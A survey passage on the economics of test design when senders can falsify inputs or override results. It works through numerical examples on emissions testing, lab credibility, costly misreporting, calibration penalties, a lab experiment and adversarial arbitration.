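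## Tests whose inputs can be falsified

In Ball and Kattwinkel's model, an impostor's chance of passing a given test is fixed. In practice, a sender can often raise that chance by spending money to change what the test measures. Some car makers did this with defeat devices, and Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example. Under emissions law, a defeat device is a component that detects test conditions and changes how the engine runs, so that the car pollutes less in the laboratory than on the road (*Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, 2026). Some smartphones contain software that boosts performance during common benchmarks, according to *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025).

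Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, work out the best test for a regulator who knows that carmakers can falsify the test's inputs. They find that the regulator should set the passing mark above the real standard and let the makers of compliant cars reach it by falsifying.

### A passing mark above the standard

Let s be the legal emissions limit minus a car's true emissions, so the car complies if s is at least 0. The regulator gains s from approving the car and 0 from rejecting it. The manufacturer gains 1 from approval whatever the car emits.

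The regulator first publishes a test and commits to it. The manufacturer knows s and can secretly make the car measure as t, at a cost of γ|t − s|. The intensity γ reflects engineering work, expected fines and possible damage to the manufacturer's reputation. The car then passes or fails the test, and the regulator makes its decision.

A test needs only two possible results when falsification is secret. The regulator's response to a result cannot depend on falsification it does not see, so merging all the results that lead to approval would not change what manufacturers do.

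Suppose s is spread evenly from −1 to 1. Without a test, the regulator gains nothing on average, whether it approves every car or none. If it always decided correctly, it would gain 0.25 per car.

Now suppose γ is 2 and the regulator passes every car that measures 0 or more. Falsification is worthwhile if it costs less than 1, so every car above −0.5 passes and the regulator's gain is only 0.19. At γ = 1, falsification is worthwhile for every non-compliant car, so the test is worthless.

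With γ = 2, the regulator should raise the mark to 0.5. The maker of a car at −0.1 would then have to spend 1.2 on an approval worth 1, so it does not try. The maker of a car at 0.2 spends 0.6 and passes. At 0, the maker breaks even. All compliant cars pass and all others fail, so the regulator gains the full 0.25. Perez-Richet and Skreta call such falsification productive because it helps compliant cars win approval without helping the others.

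The right mark is 1/γ whenever γ is at least 1. A higher mark would make some barely compliant cars fail, and a lower one would let some non-compliant cars pass.

### When falsification is cheap

If γ is below 1, the regulator would need a mark above 1, but no car is that clean. With γ = 0.5 and a mark of 1, the maker of a car at −0.4 could reach the mark at a cost of 0.7, and would do so if the car otherwise had no chance.

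The regulator can prevent this by approving 30 per cent of the cars that measure −0.4. Falsification then raises such a car's chance of approval by 0.7, exactly what it costs, so its maker has nothing to gain. More generally, the best test approves a car that measures s, below the mark of 1, with probability

1 − γ(1 − s),

or never, if this number is negative.

The makers of compliant cars below the mark are also indifferent between accepting these odds and falsifying. The regulator wants them to falsify, because their cars then pass for certain. It can make them strictly prefer to falsify by failing every car that measures between 0 and the mark. A car that measured −0.4 would then sometimes pass, even though one that measured 0.9 would always fail.

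To see why no other test does better, let p be the highest approval probability that a test offers and m the measurement that earns it. Any manufacturer can falsify its car's measurement to reach m, so a car of type s below m must have an approval probability of at least p − γ(m − s). Perez-Richet and Skreta's test gives non-compliant cars only this minimum and gives all compliant cars p. A high m helps because it lowers the minimum for non-compliant cars.

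The table shows averages per car. The fifth column is for the best test that gives nobody a reason to falsify.

| Falsification cost γ | Passing mark | Non-compliant cars approved | Regulator's gain | Regulator's gain without falsification | Manufacturer's gain | Spent on falsification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | 63% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 25% | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
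| 1 | 1 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.249 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

The regulator's gain falls to zero as γ does. If falsification is free, every manufacturer chooses whichever measurement is most likely to win approval, so the result gives the regulator no information about the car.

The regulator may also have to reject some compliant cars at random if non-compliant ones are more common or more harmful. Suppose s is spread evenly from −3 to 2, manufacturers can only make cars look cleaner than they are, and γ is 1/8. If all compliant cars passed, the regulator would have to approve even the dirtiest cars with probability 3/8 to stop their makers from falsifying. It does better by approving compliant cars only half the time, because it can then reject every car below −2.

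### Why a test that nobody falsifies does worse

To remove every reason to falsify, the regulator can let the approval probability rise by at most γ per unit of s. It therefore cannot have the jump from 0 to 1 that it wants at the legal limit.

At γ = 1, the best such test approves a car at s with probability 1/2 + s if s is between −0.5 and 0.5, always if s is higher, and never if s is lower. It approves a car at 0.1 with probability 0.6 and one at −0.1 with probability 0.4. With a passing mark of 1, the first car always passes and the second never does, because falsifying up to the mark costs 0.9 for the first and 1.1 for the second.

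The revelation principle therefore fails here, as it did in the scholarship example, even though these costs satisfy the triangle inequality. It would hold if the regulator could charge fees, as Severinov and Tam's seller could. Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that the regulator cannot, so manufacturers waste money on falsification instead of paying it as a fee.

### Who pays for the better decisions

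In the table, only the makers of compliant cars spend anything on falsification. At γ = 1, they spend an average of 0.5 per car, half of what approval is worth to them. The maker of a car that only just complies spends as much as approval is worth.

At γ = 1, using the best test that nobody falsifies would raise manufacturers' average gain per car from 0.25 to 0.5, and the regulator would lose only 0.02. A regulator that gave manufacturers' gains even a tenth of the weight of its own would therefore prefer that test. The case for productive falsification is stronger at γ = 1/2, where the regulator gains 0.04 from it and manufacturers as a group lose nothing.

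Raising the falsification cost γ hurts manufacturers up to γ = 1, because it lets the regulator approve fewer non-compliant cars. Further increases help manufacturers, because the regulator lowers the pass mark and the makers of compliant cars spend less to reach it.

If the regulator would reject every car without a test, higher costs also help manufacturers at first. In the example with s between −3 and 2, their average gain rises from 0 at γ = 0 to 0.4 at γ = 1/4. It then falls to 0.2 at γ = 1/2 before climbing back towards 0.4. At low γ, a higher cost makes the test credible enough for the regulator to approve more cars. (At γ = 0 in the evenly balanced example, the regulator is indifferent between approving and rejecting everything. The table uses the tests that are most generous to manufacturers when γ is low.)

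A designer that gives some weight to falsification costs may need more than a test. *Score-based mechanisms*, a preliminary draft by Perez-Richet and Skreta, gives the example of a college that wants to admit students with high scores, and students with low scores only if they are football fans. Any student with a low score can fake a high one at a cost equal to the value of admission. If the college ignores this cost, it can admit everyone who shows a high score and rely on the fans to fake one.

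If it counts the cost, it can instead admit every low-scoring fan but demand a high score from only three in four of them. To stop other low scorers from posing as fans, it admits a quarter of them on their real scores. Both groups then gain 1/4 on average. The college has to ask students about their interests and must be held to its decisions, neither of which was necessary before. (The draft prints a loss from falsification that is too small to make this rule the best one, but a larger loss would.)

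### When the receiver sees how much the sender falsifies

Perez-Richet and Skreta also consider a receiver who learns the sender's falsification policy before deciding. For example, the receiver might learn what share of a manufacturer's dirty cars carry a defeat device, but not whether a particular car has one.

They find the best test for the case of two types. In the product example, one product in three works, and the receiver approves a product if it believes the chance that the product works is at least 1/2. Suppose the sender can, for free, give a bad product the same test results as a good one. If the sender does this secretly, no test helps the receiver, which rejects every product and is right 67 per cent of the time.

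Observing the policy does not help the receiver either if the test has only two grades. Even if the test is perfectly accurate, the sender can falsify half of its bad products and the receiver will still approve every product that passes, as with a committed sender in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

The receiver does much better with three grades:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good product | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
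| Bad product | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 |

Without falsification, a product graded B is equally likely to be good or bad, because bad products are twice as common. The receiver therefore approves products graded A or B, which make up 4/9 of the sender's products.

If the sender falsifies some of its bad products, the falsified ones get a B one time in three instead of one in six. A product with a B is then more likely to be bad, so the receiver rejects it. The sender loses approval for every product with a B, including its good ones. If it falsifies more than half of its bad products, the receiver rejects products with an A too. Falsifying half again wins approval for 4/9 of all products, so the sender gains nothing from falsification. The receiver is right 89 per cent of the time.

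Perez-Richet and Skreta call this loss of value a devaluation. The more the sender falsifies, the more grades it devalues. For example, if it falsifies a quarter of its bad products, a grade that would have meant a 60 per cent chance of a good product now means 50 per cent. If it falsifies 40 per cent of them, a grade that would have meant 75 per cent now means 50 per cent.

The best test has a continuous range of passing grades and a single failing grade, which only bad products get. The designer sets the frequency of each passing grade so that falsifying more would lose as much in approvals as it gained. With this test, the receiver in the product example is right 92 per cent of the time, even though falsification is free.

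The best test gives the receiver about three quarters of the gain that full information would provide over having no test. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that this share is always at least half, and their *Supplement to Test Design under Falsification* (2022) shows that it can come arbitrarily close to half for some priors and payoffs. Three grades are enough to achieve most of the improvement, and in their numerical analysis they always provide at least 80 per cent of the best test's value.

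Observation also helps when falsification is costly. If falsifying a bad product costs half of what approval is worth, the best test lets the receiver decide correctly 96 per cent of the time with observation and 83 per cent without it. The sender doesn't falsify in either case. With only two types, there are no barely good products whose falsification could be productive.

When there are many types, Perez-Richet and Skreta construct a good three-grade test for observed falsification, though they do not find the best one. Their test combines both ideas. Compliant cars falsify up to the highest type, while the threat of devaluation keeps non-compliant cars from doing the same. In the example with s between −1 and 1, if non-compliant cars are very slightly more common than compliant ones, the regulator's gain is close to 0.17 when falsification is free, and close to 0.20 at γ = 1/4, about twice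 what it can achieve when falsification is secret.

If the regulator could commit to rejecting every car whenever it observed any falsification, it could decide correctly every time. Being able to commit to decisions is therefore valuable when falsification is observed, but it does not improve on the best test when falsification is secret. Perez-Richet and Skreta do not model a receiver who detects only part of the falsification, though they expect devaluation would still work.

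### If the designer misjudges the cost

The regulator has to know γ to set the mark at 1/γ, but moderate mistakes do little harm. If it believes γ is 2 and sets the mark at 0.5, its gain is 0.243 if γ is actually 1.5 and 0.234 if γ is 4, but falls to 0.19 if γ is 1.

Differences between manufacturers are harder to deal with. The same problem arose when a college did not know how skilled its applicants were at gaming a test. If γ is 1 for half of all manufacturers and 4 for the others, and the regulator cannot tell them apart, the best single mark is 0.625 and its gain is about 0.21. Some non-compliant cars then pass because their makers can falsify easily, and some compliant cars fail because their makers find it harder.

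The shape of the cost matters more, because a higher mark separates cars only if dirtier ones cost more to disguise. Suppose software could make any car look as clean as necessary for the same cost C, below 1. Raising the mark would then achieve nothing, and the regulator could do no better than approve every compliant car and a share 1 − C of the others. At C = 0.5, its gain would be 0.125. Applying the model to defeat devices therefore requires knowing whether a very dirty engine is much harder to disguise than one just over the limit.

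Perez-Richet and Skreta's main theorem also requires costs to satisfy the triangle inequality, which quadratic costs like those in Kartik's model violate. *Score-based mechanisms* shows that, with such costs, a raised mark can still produce correct decisions if falsification is costly enough.

### More than one decision or applicant

A raised mark hides differences between compliant cars. At γ = 2, all cars between 0 and 0.5 measure 0.5. This does not matter for a decision to approve or reject, but it would matter to buyers who wanted to know exactly how clean each car was. Frankel and Kartik's college, by contrast, would lose no information if it knew its applicants' gaming ability.

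Perez-Richet and Skreta also assume that the regulator can approve as many cars as it likes. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) finds that when applicants compete for limited funds, the best rule allocates the money partly at random near the cut-off. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) extends the problem to applicants who can change several attributes at a cost.

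### Designers who cannot promise future tests

When falsification is secret, the regulator does not need to commit to its decisions, because it is willing to approve after a pass and reject after a fail. But it must commit to the test and see only whether the car passed or failed. If it saw that a car had measured −0.4, it would reject that car, and random approvals could no longer discourage falsification.

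This commitment is harder to keep when testing continues over time. In *Dynamic Test Design*, Cetemen and Dilmé (2026) study an employer who at each moment hires a worker, fires him or pays to keep him on probation. During probation, the employer chooses how often a test will pass a good worker and how often it will fail a bad one. A bad worker can avoid failing, and may pass, by imitating a good one, but this takes effort. The employer cannot commit to future tests, although a pass always leads to hiring and a fail to firing.

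A bad worker does not imitate a good one as long as

pass rate × gain from passing + fail rate × loss from failing ≤ cost of imitation,

where the pass rate is the rate at which he would pass if he imitated, and the fail rate is the rate at which he would fail if he did not. He compares passing or failing with what he expects from staying on probation. If his prospects are poor, he has little to lose from failing, so the employer can look for failures intensively without provoking imitation. If they are good, he has little to gain from passing, and the employer can look for passes more intensively.

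In one of Cetemen and Dilmé's numerical examples, hiring is worth 1 to the worker and firing −1, while imitation costs 1.6 per unit of time. When the worker's expected value of staying on probation is −0.44, a test that looks only for failures can produce up to 2.9 of them per unit of time, while a test that looks only for passes can produce at most 1.1. The best test looks for only one kind of result, except at certain beliefs that stay constant until a result arrives.

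In the paper's equilibria, bad workers never imitate good ones, and probation always ends in the right decision. The drawback is delay, which is longer for bad workers when the employer looks only for passes and for good workers when it looks only for failures. If imitation is cheap and probation is expensive, the employer hires or fires at once and risks a mistake.

An employer that could commit to a plan might look only for passes, at a constant rate, and never fire anyone, so a bad worker would stay on probation forever. Without commitment, the employer would eventually become pessimistic enough to prefer firing a worker who had not yet passed, even though its best plan at the outset included testing him for longer.

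Cetemen and Dilmé show that random approvals, which pass some bad workers by mistake, do not help this employer. These approvals end some probations before the employer has learned anything, and they do not allow it to use a more informative test.

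## Test results that can be overridden

A manufacturer that cannot alter what a test measures may still be able to pressure the laboratory that reports the result. The receiver then knows how the test works, but not whether the reported result is genuine. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) model this problem in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*. The sender publicly announces a reporting policy, which may include deliberate errors, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. The report follows this policy with probability χ, the report's credibility. Otherwise the sender learns the truth and sends any message it likes, at no cost. The receiver sees the message but not whether it came from the policy or from the sender's free choice. The model reduces to Bayesian persuasion at χ = 1 and to cheap talk at χ = 0.

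### Credibility in the product example

As before, one product in three works, and the receiver approves if it believes with probability at least 1/2 that the product does. A sender that can override the report always says "it works". If the announced policy reports a bad product honestly with probability h, the receiver therefore hears "it works" about a bad product with probability 1 − χh. Bad products are twice as common as good ones, so the receiver approves only if this probability is at most 1/2, which requires

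h ≥ 1/(2χ).

| Credibility χ | Bad products the policy must report honestly | Probability of approval | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 67% | 67% |
| 3/4 | 2/3 | 67% | 67% |
| 1/2 | all | 67% | 67% |
| below 1/2 | no policy is honest enough | 0% | 67% |

As credibility falls from 1 to 1/2, the sender announces a more honest policy to make up for the overrides, whereas it responds to a better lie detector by lying more. In both cases, the sender keeps the receiver's belief after an approved message at exactly 1/2, so the receiver gains nothing.

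Below χ = 1/2, the sender cannot win approval by making the policy more honest. Even if the policy reports every bad product truthfully, "it works" is true with probability only 1/(3 − 2χ), which is less than 1/2. Other messages do not help, for much the same reason as with free talk. The sender would override bad results with whichever messages won approval, and too many of the products described by those messages would be bad.

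A more sceptical receiver requires a more credible report. When the prosecutor's defendants are guilty with probability 0.3, χ must be at least 57 per cent, and if that probability were 0.1, χ would have to be at least 89 per cent. A lie detector helped the judge above the same detection probabilities, because both thresholds are the share of false claims that must be stopped before a judge will convict, if the prosecutor would otherwise always claim guilt.

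Credibility matters here only for bad products, because the sender says "it works" about a good product whether or not it can override the report. A laboratory would be credible enough if it gave in to every request about good products but resisted half of the requests about bad ones. An earlier version of the paper, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2019), similarly finds that the sender in a model of public persuasion especially wants its reports to be immune to influence in bad states.

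### How a small loss of credibility can end persuasion

Lipnowski and colleagues prove that a sudden drop like the one at χ = 1/2 in the product example occurs at some prior and some level of credibility whenever sender and receiver have any conflict. They have no conflict if a fully informed receiver would always take the sender's favourite action.

The proof starts from the fact that a sender able to override sends only the messages that benefit it most. Those messages therefore include at least a share 1 − χ of the cases in every state, good or bad. As χ falls, the share of bad cases among them grows until the receiver no longer responds as the sender wants. The receiver's action changes at a threshold, so the sender then loses everything it gained from those messages.

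The sender's payoff rarely collapses when χ falls just below 1. It survives a small loss of credibility as long as the sender can win its favourite action while the receiver still thinks every state is possible. The payoff can collapse if, for example, the receiver breaks even on a product that works and loses on one that does not, because it then approves only if it is certain the product works. With full commitment, the sender reports honestly and wins approval for a third of its products. At χ = 0.99, "it works" is still true 98 per cent of the time, but the receiver rejects everything. Lipnowski and colleagues show that almost any small change in the payoffs removes this problem.

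The sender's payoffs are also the same whether it announces the policy before or after finding out that it can override the report, because a sender that already knows it will override the report can make the same announcement as one that cannot override it.

### A receiver that gains from weaker credibility

With only two possible decisions, the receiver in the product example is equally well off at every χ, but a third decision can change this. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The country's central bank reports on the economy, which is equally likely to be good or bad.

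| | Good economy | Bad economy |
|---|---|---|
| Large investment (2) | 1 | −1 |
| Small investment (1) | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| No investment (0) | 0 | 0 |

The entries are the firm's profits. The firm makes the large investment if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4, and no investment if it thinks that probability is below 1/4. Without a report, it makes the small investment and earns 1/4 on average.

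If the bank is fully credible, the leader has it report "good" in three quarters of good economies and one quarter of bad ones. After a "good" report, the firm puts the probability of a good economy at 3/4 and invests 2. After a "bad" report, it puts that probability at 1/4, which is just enough for it to invest 1. Average investment is 1.5, but the firm still earns only 1/4.

Now let χ be 2/3. Under the same policy, the leader's overrides to "good" would lower the firm's belief after "good" below 3/4, so the firm would never invest 2. The leader therefore has the bank report the full truth. The firm hears "good" in every good economy and, because of overrides, in a third of bad ones. Its belief after "good" is (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4, so it invests 2. When it hears "bad", it knows the economy is bad and invests nothing.

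| Credibility χ | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 3/4 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| below 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The firm gains because the leader has to reveal some bad news to keep good news believable. A fully credible bank could make its bad reports vague enough that the firm would still invest a little. Between χ = 3/4 and χ = 2/3, the bank must sometimes admit that the economy is bad, and the firm avoids a losing investment. Just below 2/3, even complete honesty does not make good news believable enough, so the leader can do no better than have the bank reveal nothing, and the firm's gain disappears.

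Lipnowski and colleagues call this productive mistrust. They prove that it occurs for some prior in almost every model where a fully credible sender would withhold useful information in its bad reports. The product example does not meet this condition, because the receiver already knows that every rejected product is bad. The result also assumes that both sides play the sender's preferred equilibrium. The firm would do even better, earning 1/2, with an honest bank that nobody could override.

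### Paying to change a result

An official who falsifies a test result may risk her job, and a firm that does so may have to bribe someone. In such cases the sender can always override the result, but doing so is costly. *Bayesian persuasion with costly messages* (Nguyen and Tan, 2021) models a sender who commits to a test, sees the result in private, and then sends a message whose cost depends on both the result and the message. Perez-Richet and Skreta's carmakers, by contrast, change what goes into the test.

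Suppose approval is worth 1 to the sender in the product example, and reporting anything other than the true result costs it c. The sender chooses the test that is best under full commitment, which every good product and half of the bad ones pass. If c is at least 1, the sender has no reason to report a pass when its product fails, so the sender wins approval two thirds of the time, as with full commitment.

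When c is below 1, the receiver can't always approve after a reported pass, because every sender with a fail would then report a pass and the receiver would have to reject all reported passes. But at a belief of 1/2 the receiver is indifferent, so it can approve with probability c. The gain from misreporting then equals its cost, so the sender reports truthfully and wins approval with probability 2c/3. No test does better. Because two thirds of products are bad, some message must lead to rejection, and a sender that sends this message must not prefer to pay c for a better one.

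So the sender's payoff falls gradually as the cost of overriding falls, whereas it collapsed when credibility fell below 1/2. The receiver can make overriding less tempting by approving less often. This doesn't work when overrides are free, because the sender will then override the result for any chance of approval, however small.

Nguyen and Tan give general conditions, which hold in many commonly studied games, under which the sender reports everything the test shows. The receiver may still not learn the truth, because the sender may have chosen an uninformative test. In a 2019 version of the paper, they treat weak commitment as a communication cost of sustaining the beliefs the sender wants to create, and they apply this approach to a lobbyist who decides what new information to produce.

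### Paying for claims that do not match the record

The receiver in both of these models knows the announced policy, whereas customers of an online platform usually know nothing about the algorithm behind its recommendations. Outsiders can still compare the platform's forecasts with what happens. Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, use the example of the property website Redfin, where the label "hot" is supposed to mean that a home has at least a 70 per cent chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of the 2,150 hot homes they followed in Cook County, Illinois, in March 2018, 53.1 per cent had an accepted offer within two weeks.

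In their model, a message is a claim about probabilities, such as "this product works with probability 1/2". A sender is calibrated if its claims match the true frequencies, so that half of the products it describes this way work. Otherwise it incurs a cost of λ times the average distance between claimed and true probabilities. This cost may represent damage to its reputation.

In the product example, suppose the sender says "1/2" about every good product and half of the bad ones, and "0" about the rest. These claims are calibrated. If the sender also says "1/2" about an additional bad product, that claim is off by 1/2, so the sender incurs a penalty of λ/2. Full commitment therefore requires λ to be at least 2. When λ is lower, the receiver approves with probability λ/2 after hearing "1/2", and the overall probability of approval is λ/3.

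| What protects the result | Approval two thirds of the time, as with full commitment | Approval otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides are possible only with probability 1 − χ | if χ ≥ 1/2 | 0 |
| Each misreport costs c | if c ≥ 1 | 2c/3 |
| Wrong frequencies cost λ per unit | if λ ≥ 2 | λ/3 |

In Kartik's model, high lying costs lead the sender to reveal almost everything, because it can avoid them only by naming its exact type. Guo and Shmaya's sender can pool good and bad products without penalty as long as it states the right proportion of good ones. In the product example, severe punishment for individual lies makes every decision correct, but with equally severe punishment for wrong frequencies, the receiver decides correctly only 67 per cent of the time.

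A sender with a low λ also makes more extreme claims. Suppose 3/8 of products are useful and give the receiver a payoff of 1, half are useless and give −1, and 1/8 are harmful and give −2. When λ is at least 2, the sender recommends all the useful products and three quarters of the useless ones, and the receiver buys every recommended product. When λ is at most 5/4, the sender does best by recommending the useful products, a quarter of the useless ones and all the harmful ones, and describing the rest as certainly useless.

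Recommending the harmful products makes the two messages differ more, because the second group now contains only useless products. Moving a product from that group to the recommended one therefore distorts the claimed frequencies more, at a cost of 4λ/5 instead of λ/2. The receiver can then buy more often without tempting the sender to cheat. At λ = 1, the sender makes a sale half the time, compared with 3/8 of the time if it used the messages that are best under full commitment. This calculation treats all mistakes about a product's type as equally serious, but a platform might face a larger penalty for recommending a harmful product than a useless one.

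Calibration is best for the sender in these examples because even a small misstatement has a cost proportional to its size. Guo and Shmaya also consider the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure of distance under which a small misstatement costs almost nothing. The sender then overstates its case, as Kartik's senders do when costs are quadratic. In the product example at λ = 2, it claims a 70 per cent chance of working for a group in which only half work. The receiver knows this and approves, and the sender keeps 0.55 after the cost of the misstatement is deducted, compared with 0.67 under full commitment. Guo and Shmaya see the same pattern in Redfin's label, but two weeks of data from one county cannot show whether the company chose to overstate or its algorithm was too optimistic.

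In almost every game, the sender can get as close as it likes to its full-commitment payoff if λ is high enough. The exception is again a receiver that at best breaks even. If small misstatements carry almost no penalty, this receiver never approves, however high λ is, because the sender can always pass off a few bad products as good.

A high λ does not by itself rule out an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores all messages. Guo and Shmaya argue that ignoring them would be unreasonable, because a receiver told that a product is certain to work should realise that the claim would be very costly to the sender if it were far from the truth. They show that only the sender's full-commitment strategies survive this reasoning when λ is high and small misstatements have a proportional cost.

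### An experiment on commitment

In *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) tested how people behave when reports may be overridden. The experiment in their 2019 working paper involved 384 students at New York University and used the same probabilities as the product example. The computer draws a ball from an urn holding one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver earns $2 for guessing its colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 if the receiver guesses red.

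The sender first chooses a reporting policy, which the receiver sees. The sender then learns the colour and can secretly revise the policy. The message comes from the original policy with probability 20, 80 or 100 per cent, depending on the treatment. In three of the six treatments, the sender can send any message. In the other three, messages are hard evidence, so the sender can say "red" only about a red ball and "blue" only about a blue one, or send a blank message. Each student took part in one treatment and played 25 rounds in the same role, with a new partner drawn at random each round. The analysis covers the last ten rounds.

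Commitment should make messages more informative when senders can say anything, because it makes the messages credible, and less informative when senders have hard evidence. With hard evidence and little commitment, the receiver learns the ball's color, as in the hard-evidence benchmark. A sender with full commitment can instead promise a blank message for every red ball and half of the blue ones. The receiver is then willing to guess red after a blank, and the outcome is the same as under full commitment when senders can say anything.

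Fréchette and colleagues measured the information senders conveyed as the correlation between the ball's colour and the guess a perfectly rational receiver would make. The correlation is 1 if senders reveal everything and 0 if their messages are useless.

| Chance that the original policy applies | Any message: predicted | Any message: observed | Hard evidence: predicted | Hard evidence: observed |
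|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The changes go in the predicted directions. When senders could say anything, 80 per cent commitment was as good as 100 per cent and 20 per cent was useless, as the calculation with χ predicts. No treatment had a commitment probability near 1/2, so the experiment does not show how sudden the collapse is.

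Senders and receivers both seem to have understood what commitment does. With free messages and 80 per cent commitment, the average correlation was 0.43 for senders' original policies but 0.02 for their revised ones, because most senders who saw a blue ball switched to "red". Receivers paid attention to the announced policy when it was sure to apply and largely ignored it when it applied only 20 per cent of the time.

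The largest departure from theory is at full commitment, where senders should reveal the same amount under both rules. Senders with hard evidence revealed far more than senders who could say anything. Dislike of lying cannot explain this gap, because it would make senders who can lie reveal more than predicted, and they revealed less. Fréchette and colleagues suggest that some senders are "commitment blind", choosing a policy as if they could not commit to it. Such a sender reveals everything when she has hard evidence, because she shows every red ball, and reveals nothing when she can say anything, because she always says "red". In the treatments with partial commitment, where each sender makes the choice both with and without commitment, they found a group who behaved this way. A statistical model that includes such senders reproduces a considerable part of the gap.

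The excess with hard evidence also appears on a second measure, but the shortfall without it does not. This measure is the difference between a rational receiver's average belief in red when the ball is red and when it is blue. At full commitment, theory predicts a difference of 0.25 under both rules. The observed difference was 0.69 with hard evidence and 0.30 with free messages. The shortfall may appear only in the correlation because some senders lied a little too often. Their messages still carried information but left the belief in red just below 1/2, where a rational receiver guesses blue and the correlation treats them as uninformative.

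The actual guesses show a similar gap. At full commitment, their correlation with the ball's colour was 0.68 with hard evidence and 0.22 without it. Fréchette and colleagues take this as a reason to make misreporting harder even for senders who can already commit to a policy, although in theory doing so would make no difference.

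## Two opposed parties who can both falsify

In most of the models so far, the receiver hears from one sender. Courts usually hear from two, who know much the same facts and want opposite decisions. Some researchers hope that language models debating each other could help a human judge in a similar way. An opponent has a reason to expose a lie or offset it. But if the opponent can falsify evidence too, the receiver may hear two false accounts, and both sides spend resources producing them.

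### How much evidence to hear

Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs* (2009), study an arbiter who decides how much a defendant owes a plaintiff. Both parties know the right amount t, and the arbiter does not. A party that claims m pays a fixed cost f to present its case and ½(m − t)² to falsify it, since experts, for example, charge more the further they depart from the truth. If the arbiter awards a, the plaintiff gets

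a − ½(m − t)² − f,

and the defendant gets the same with −a in place of a. The arbiter wants to minimise w(a − t)² plus everything the parties spend, where w is the weight she puts on accuracy. Claims have no upper or lower limit.

If she hears nobody, she awards the average amount and expects a loss of V, which is w times the variance of t. If she hears only the plaintiff, he claims t + 1 and she subtracts 1. Each extra unit he claims raises the award by one unit whether or not she subtracts 1, so he exaggerates until the marginal cost, m − t, is also 1.

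If she hears both, she awards the average of the two claims. Each claim then has half as much influence, so each party distorts by 1/2 instead of 1. Falsification costs rise with the square of the distortion, so two distortions of 1/2 cost less in total than one of 1.

| Parties heard | Claims if t = 10 | Loss from wrong awards | Cost of falsification | Fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | V | 0 | 0 |
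| One | 11 (plaintiff) | 0 | 1/2 | f |
| Both | 10.5 and 9.5 | 0 | 1/4 | 2f |

Hearing a second party is therefore worthwhile if its fixed cost, f, is at most 1/4, the amount it saves in falsification. In that case, hearing both parties is better than hearing nobody if V is at least 2f + 1/4. If f is above 1/4, the arbiter should hear one party when V is at least f + 1/2, and otherwise nobody.

Critics of adversarial trials, such as Gordon Tullock, have objected that the two sides duplicate each other's costs of misleading the court. In this model, the opponent duplicates only the fixed cost. The opponent also adds no information, because the arbiter can already work out t from one claim, as the receiver could in Kartik and colleagues' model with an unlimited scale. An arbiter who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to hear a second party. Emons and Fluet expect a second party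 to add information if each party observes t with its own error.

The result for two parties depends on what the arbiter believes when the claims are not exactly 1 apart. She assumes that only one party has departed from its usual distortion, and that either party is equally likely to be the one. If she suspected one party more, she would give the other's claim more weight, and total falsification costs would rise.

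### Ignoring reports and hearing parties in turn

The arbiter can discourage falsification by committing to leave some reports unread. Suppose V is 0.2 and f is 0.01. Her expected loss from hearing both parties is 0.27, so without this option she would hear nobody. If she commits to reading the reports with probability 0.4, each party distorts by only 0.2. Her expected loss is then 0.18, of which 0.12 comes from cases she decides without reading the reports.

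Letting the defendant answer the plaintiff can eliminate falsification. Emons and Fluet construct an equilibrium in which the defendant responds to an exaggerated claim by understating the damages. When the plaintiff's claim is the higher one, the arbiter attributes the disagreement to him and infers t from the defendant's reply. For example, if t is 10 and the plaintiff claims 11, their conditions imply that the defendant claims about 9.16 and the arbiter still awards 10. The plaintiff incurs the cost of exaggerating but gains nothing, so he tells the truth. The defendant then does too, because a small gap between the claims hardly changes the award.

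The equilibrium in which both parties distort by 1/2 also exists when they speak in turn, and it is unclear why they would coordinate on the honest one instead. In theory, the arbiter could stop all falsification by punishing both parties heavily whenever their claims differ. Emons and Fluet leave out such punishments because perjury cases are rare and slanted testimony is common.

### When one side has to win

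A regulator who must approve or reject a product cannot split the difference between two claims, as an arbiter who sets an amount can. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two senders who both know the state t and want to influence such a decision. In a symmetric example, approval is worth t to the receiver, t + 1 to the sender who supports it and t − 1 to the sender who opposes it, while rejection is worth 0 to all three. The senders therefore disagree whenever t is between −1 and 1. They report simultaneously, and a sender who reports the number m loses (m − t)², whichever side wins.

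The two parties cannot both always be honest. Suppose the receiver expects them to be, but sees the supporter report 0.1 and the opponent report −0.1. Either the supporter has lied about a state of −0.1 or the opponent has lied about a state of 0.1. Whichever party the receiver sides with would gain by telling its lie.

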